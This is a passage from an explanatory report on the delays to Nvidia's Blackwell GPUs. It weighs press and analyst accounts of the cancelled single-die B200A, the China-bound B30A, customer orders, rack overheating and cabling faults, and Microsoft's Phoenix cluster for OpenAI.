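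In January 2025 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had discontinued the B200A and would give single-die B300 chips low priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly prioritizing dual-die Blackwell GPUs with CoWoS-L packaging*. Reports from around that time still mentioned the air-cooled rack. Patel and colleagues referred to an air-cooled B300A system at the end of December, and one of the press reports that TrendForce relayed in January said the GB300A would ramp up in the second half of 2025. Another of those reports described demand for the GB200A as limited and interest in the GB300A as lukewarm.

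The simplest explanation is that Nvidia no longer needed a substitute. The B200A was due around the second quarter of 2025 and made sense only if CoWoS-L was still badly constrained by then. But Nvidia had already sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter that ended in January. With two-die GPUs available in quantity, few customers had reason to choose the B200A, which had half the bandwidth.

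In March 2025, SemiAnalysis reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) that Nvidia had renamed the B300A "B300" and would put 16 of the single-die packages on a board called the HGX B300 NVL16. The packages would use CoWoS-L, even though the original reasons for a single-die chip had been the maturity and capacity of CoWoS-S. SemiAnalysis inferred that CoWoS-L yields had stabilized after a "shaky start".

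That inference depends on the board having single-die packages, and its published memory size does not establish that it does. Supermicro (2025), a server maker, listed 2.3 terabytes of memory when it announced systems with the board that month. Sixteen single-die packages with 144 gigabytes each would provide that much, but so would eight two-die packages with 288 gigabytes each. The "16" in the board's name does not establish the number of packages either, because Nvidia had just announced that it would start counting each die as a GPU in its next generation.

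### Whether Nvidia cancelled the HGX B200

If Nvidia cancelled the HGX B200 at all, it did so for only a few months. On February 5, 2025, Supermicro said its air-cooled and liquid-cooled HGX B200 servers were in full production. The cloud company CoreWeave first deployed HGX B200 servers that month, for a customer with more than 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. If all of those GPUs were on HGX boards, the customer had at least 1,250 boards.

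AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025) shows that Amazon was renting out eight-GPU B200 servers by May 15. Amazon lists 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory per server, or 180 per GPU, more than the 144 SemiAnalysis gave as the B200A's maximum, so these GPUs were not B200As under another name. In March, TechInsights had also found two compute dies and eight memory stacks in the HGX B200 GPU it examined.

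SemiAnalysis could still have been right that Nvidia would make the B200 for HGX servers in low volumes in late 2024. It may also have been right about the B100, since the boards that Supermicro, CoreWeave and Amazon announced all used the B200. But it wrongly expected the B200A to replace the B200 on those boards afterward. TrendForce's forecast for the B200 was closer to what happened.

### The single-die design in China

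A single-die Blackwell appeared again in plans for China, where US export rules limit the performance of the chips Nvidia can sell. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025), a Reuters report from August, describes a single-die chip tentatively called the B30A. Two days later, when asked about the B30A, Huang confirmed that Nvidia was discussing a possible new chip for China with the US government (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*).

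The B30A's reported specifications closely resemble the B200A's. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* gives it one die and up to 144 gigabytes of memory. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* describes it as a version of Blackwell Ultra, so it probably does not use the original B102 die. Analysts at GF Securities instead believe it has two dies, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s B30A ‘Blackwell’ Chip For China Rumored to Feature Dual-Die Design*.

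The US government stopped the B30A before it went on general sale. In November 2025, Business Recorder (2025) carried a report that Nvidia had given samples to several Chinese customers, but that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit sales. New US rules in January 2026 allowed exports of the older H200 to approved Chinese customers but did not cover Blackwell, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Blackwell B300 servers were still banned from export in late November 2026, but Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found sellers in Shenzhen asking up to $3.4 million for one.

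## What customers expected and what they received

Customers whose Blackwell orders were late had no B200A to buy, so they could either wait for the two-die GPU or take more Hopper chips. The flaw's effect on these customers is hard to isolate because the racks that held the new GPUs also had faults.

### The orders

The best-known order figures come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information in August 2024. According to DatacenterDynamics, a trade site that summarized the story, Google ordered more than 400,000 GB200 chips for well over $10 billion, and Meta placed a $10 billion order. Microsoft expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 GB200 GPUs ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025. Business Reporter wrote that Microsoft had "nothing to add" when asked about the story.

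It is unclear whether the figure of 400,000 refers to GPUs or to GB200 modules, which contain two GPUs each. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, a later SemiAnalysis article (Patel and Nishball, 2025), gives the price of an NVL72 rack as $3.1 million for a typical large cloud company. At that price, 400,000 GPUs would cost about $17 billion and 400,000 GB200 modules about $34 billion. Google's sources probably meant GPUs, since $17 billion is closer to the reported value.

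Bisnow's *Nvidia Chip Delay Could Slow Big Tech's AI Data Center Push* treats 65,000 GPUs as Microsoft's whole order, after a recent 20% increase. These would fill about 900 racks and cost about $2.8 billion. But Reuters' *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (2025) lists Microsoft as one of four companies that had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. The 65,000 GPUs were therefore probably OpenAI's share of the order, unless Microsoft ordered far more in the meantime.

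### From delivery to a working cluster

A large cluster usually takes about three more months to get running once the GPUs have arrived, according to DatacenterDynamics. Technicians have to connect each rack to power, coolant and the network, test it under load and replace whatever fails. Training a large model then uses thousands of GPUs in one job. The GPUs constantly exchange results, so a single bad link can stall all of them.

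Microsoft's engineers had planned to hand OpenAI its cluster in January 2025, so they needed most of the GPUs by about October 2024. Bisnow reported that by August the handover had moved to early spring.

Because Microsoft needed three months for setup, GPUs arriving in the first quarter of 2025 would be useful only in the second. Setup doesn't lengthen the delay, since Microsoft would have needed that time anyway. But operators find problems with a new kind of rack during setup, so a late chip also means they find those problems later.

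### What Meta and Supermicro said

In March 2024 a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company expected its first Blackwell shipments later that year. *Meta expects first shipments of new Nvidia chips later this year* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2024) reports that Meta had at first said it would not receive the chips until at least 2025, then withdrew that forecast as a mistake. Meta gave no quantity, so any shipment by the end of 2024 would have met the corrected forecast.

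According to the same Reuters story, Kress told analysts that week that Blackwell would come to market in 2024 but that shipment volume would not ramp up until 2025. She can't have meant fiscal 2025, which had already begun. If Reuters paraphrased her correctly, Nvidia was planning a 2025 volume ramp months before anyone reported a flaw. In that case, Huang's schedule in May was faster than the one customers had heard in March, and the delay is hard to measure because Blackwell was barely late by the March schedule.

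Soon after reports of a GB200 delay emerged, an analyst asked Charles Liang, chief executive of the server maker Supermicro, about them on the *SMCI Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). "We heard NVIDIA may have some delay," Liang replied, adding that it had "pushed out a little bit". Supermicro could offer customers liquid-cooled H200 systems instead, and Liang expected the overall impact to be "not too much".

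Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* took this as confirmation, but it is weak because Liang was responding to press reports and said only that he had heard of a delay. Supermicro works closely with Nvidia and may well have known more, but Liang also had good reason to reassure shareholders. On the same call he forecast revenue of $26 billion to $30 billion for the coming fiscal year, up from $14.9 billion. The shortage that had hurt Supermicro's latest quarter was of liquid-cooling parts, which had pushed about $800 million of shipments into July.

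### Hopper as a stopgap

Hopper was a natural replacement because customers already knew how to run it and the H200 did not need the scarce CoWoS-L lines. Nvidia increased its Hopper shipments while Blackwell was late. Some customers also had many Hopper GPUs already. Meta, according to Paul and colleagues, planned to own about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and was training Llama 3 on two clusters of roughly 24,000 each. It planned to use Blackwell for later generations of the model.

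By a rough calculation, a company that filled a data center built for Blackwell with Hopper GPUs could do about two-thirds of the training work it had planned. In a data center built for 50,000 GB200 GPUs, the GPUs alone would draw 60 megawatts at 1,200 watts each, enough to run about 85,700 H100s at 700 watts. Constellation Research's *Nvidia releases MLPerf Training results as it ramps AI factories* reports Nvidia's claim that Blackwell does 2.6 times as much training work per GPU as Hopper. At that ratio, the H100s would do the work of about 33,000 Blackwell GPUs. They would also cost about 7% more in total than the planned GB200s, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that a GB200 GPU costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100.

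The shortfall was probably smaller at first than Nvidia's ratio implies, because that ratio comes from benchmark runs on working racks. A Blackwell rack that keeps failing may do less work than the Hopper servers it replaced. Later, though, a data hall full of Hopper servers has no room or power left for Blackwell.

### When the racks arrived

The most detailed delivery dates come from Culpium's September 2024 article *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, by Tim Culpan, a journalist in Taipei who cited unnamed sources. He reported that Nvidia had originally scheduled the 36-GPU racks, the NVL36, for the end of September and the NVL72 for early November. The chip problems delayed both to January. Nvidia and TSMC then fixed the problems faster than expected, and both deliveries were rescheduled for earlier, in the first week of December. The main customers included Microsoft,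 Oracle, Amazon and Meta.

Culpan put the remaining delay at about one month, which is right for the NVL72. The NVL36 was still more than two months late, but he had heard that few customers ordered it, so most customers could probably expect a delay of about one month.

The table sets these plans, and the reported plan for OpenAI's cluster, against what the companies announced.

| | Original plan | Revised plan | Announced |
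|---|---|---|---|
| NVL36 racks | End of September 2024 | January 2025, then early December 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| NVL72 racks | Early November 2024 | January 2025, then early December 2024 | One running at CoreWeave in November 2024; Dell announced first shipments on December 9 |
| Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI | January 2025 | Early spring 2025 | Completion unconfirmed; Microsoft had a GB200 system running by October 8, 2024 |
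| CoreWeave's cloud | | | General availability on February 4, 2025 |
| Oracle's cloud | | First racks in early December 2024 | Thousands of GPUs ready by April 28, 2025 |

The earliest systems were on time or early. On October 8, 2024, Microsoft posted that its Azure cloud was the first to run a GB200 system, according to Neowin, though StorageReview thought the system was for testing. Microsoft opened a trial for selected customers on November 19, according to an employee posting as MattVegas (2024). CoreWeave demonstrated an NVL72 in one of its data centers that month, DatacenterDynamics reported. In December, Dell (2024) announced that it had shipped its first NVL72 racks, for CoreWeave.

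These systems are weak evidence about the flaw, since even a low yield leaves enough chips for a demonstration. Shilov reports in *Dell ships first Nvidia Blackwell server racks* that the GB200 hardware Nvidia was shipping then still used the original, low-yield version of the GPU.

It is less clear when the corrected GPUs arrived in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat, requiring rack redesigns* gives late October as the start of their mass production and late January as the start of shipments. But Nvidia had booked $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by January 26. Either it sold a great many GPUs of the first version, or corrected ones were ready sooner, perhaps because they were made from half-finished wafers.

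Dates for usable clusters are more informative than dates for first racks. CoreWeave (2025) made its NVL72 service generally available on February 4, about three months after the demonstration. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck later named Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI as users of thousands of GPUs there, in *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave*. Buck also described Oracle's first wave of racks as ready for use, in *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Deploys Thousands of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs for Agentic AI*, and Converge Digest reported the news on April 28 in *Oracle Goes Live with NVIDIA Blackwell GB200 Racks* (2025). If Oracle's first racks did arrive in early December, the company needed more than four months to get thousands of GPUs working.

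### Overheating and faulty connections

By then customers were struggling with the racks. In November 2024 The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs overheated when 72 of them shared a rack. According to Tom's Hardware, the heat limited performance and could damage components, and Nvidia told its suppliers to change the rack design several times. An Nvidia spokesperson called such changes a normal part of development. Huang denied that the 72-GPU server had overheated in early testing.

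In January The Information reported that racks already shipped to customers were overheating and that the chips in them did not always connect to one another properly. It cited three people at suppliers and two customers who had dealt with the problems, and noted that such defects aren't unusual in a new type of chip. Reuters relayed the report that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their GB200 rack orders. Some customers were waiting for a later version of the rack, while others planned to buy older chips.

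The complaint about connections has better support than the other. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball identified the copper cabling between a rack's GPUs as unreliable even after long burn-in tests, and operators told them that poor diagnostic tools made the faults harder to trace. This supports reading "the way the chips connect" as a reference to the cabling, though it could in principle mean the link between the two dies of a single GPU, which would point back to the original flaw. New GPU masks could not have repaired the cabling or the rack's cooling system.

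The chip flaw may still have made the rack problems worse, because the wait for new GPU samples left server makers less time to test complete racks before customers wanted them.

### Microsoft's Phoenix data center

*Nvidia's customers are reportedly facing delays, shares extend decline* (Investing.com, 2025) reports that Microsoft had planned to install GB200 racks with at least 50,000 Blackwell GPUs at a site in Phoenix, Arizona. As delays mounted, OpenAI asked for Hopper chips instead, and Microsoft switched to the H200 and put far fewer Blackwell GPUs in the facility. Reuters relayed this account from The Information, which cited unnamed sources. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters.

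The Phoenix order is close in size to the 55,000 to 65,000 GPUs that Microsoft had wanted ready for OpenAI in early 2025, so the two may be the same project. If they are, the chip flaw had already delayed the project from January to early spring before anyone reported that the racks were overheating. The rack problems then gave OpenAI a reason not to wait until spring. Without the flaw, Microsoft would have received the racks sooner but would probably have had the same overheating and connection faults. The flaw can therefore explain some of the delay at Phoenix, but probably not the whole decision to switch to Hopper.

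Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* gives outside estimates that fit this account, for a Microsoft data center just west of Phoenix that OpenAI probably uses. Epoch estimates that a building that opened there in January 2025 provides about 700 H100-equivalents of computing power per megawatt, the same as one from 2023, while two that opened around September provide about 1,200. That would make sense if Microsoft filled the January building with Hopper chips and the later ones with Blackwell. But Epoch based its estimates partly on which chips were available at the time, so they are weak evidence of what Microsoft installed, and Epoch does not identify Goodyear as the Phoenix site described in the reports.

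### Getting Blackwell to work in 2025

Customers' problems with Blackwell continued well after the first shipments. The Information's 2026 retrospective, *How Nvidia and Big Customers Finally Conquered Blackwell 'Challenges'*, reported that OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers struggled through much of 2025 to set up Blackwell servers and run them reliably. Customers had been able to get Nvidia's earlier chips running within a few weeks of delivery. The sources were two Nvidia employees who work with large customers and a Meta employee who had managed the problems. All three were in a good position to know, and the Nvidia employees had little to gain by exaggerating.

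Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on the GB200 NVL72, and that developers were still training their most advanced models on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. They blamed unreliable racks and immature software.

But they also judged the rollout only slightly slower than those of earlier generations. The sources differ partly because they measured different things. A customer may have a new GPU running within weeks and still take a year to use it well. In SemiAnalysis's tests on 128 H100s, software updates during 2024 raised the share of the chips' theoretical speed used in training from 34% to 54%. But Hopper, the H100's generation, was already reliable enough to finish large training runs during that period.

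All of this could have happened without a flaw in the GPU. Huang told analysts early in 2025 that the move to Blackwell was "challenging" because the chassis, the hardware and the power delivery all had to change. Customers would have faced those changes even if the first masks had been perfect.

### Whether any AI model came late

The public record has only part of the evidence needed to show that the flaw delayed a particular AI model. That evidence would have to include a training date that the developer set before August 2024 and that depended on Blackwell. It would also have to show that the GPUs missed that date because of the low yield, rather than a leaking rack or an unfinished building, and that the developer couldn't have trained the model on Hopper in the meantime. Meta said it would train later Llama models on Blackwell but gave no date, while the reports about OpenAI's cluster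 give a date but don't name a model. Even with all of this evidence, a late training run might not mean a late release, since a developer can train a smaller model or shorten its testing.

Rack problems may also delay a later generation. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that difficulties in making a large circuit board had delayed Nvidia's Kyber rack by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact" but, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), did not say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one.
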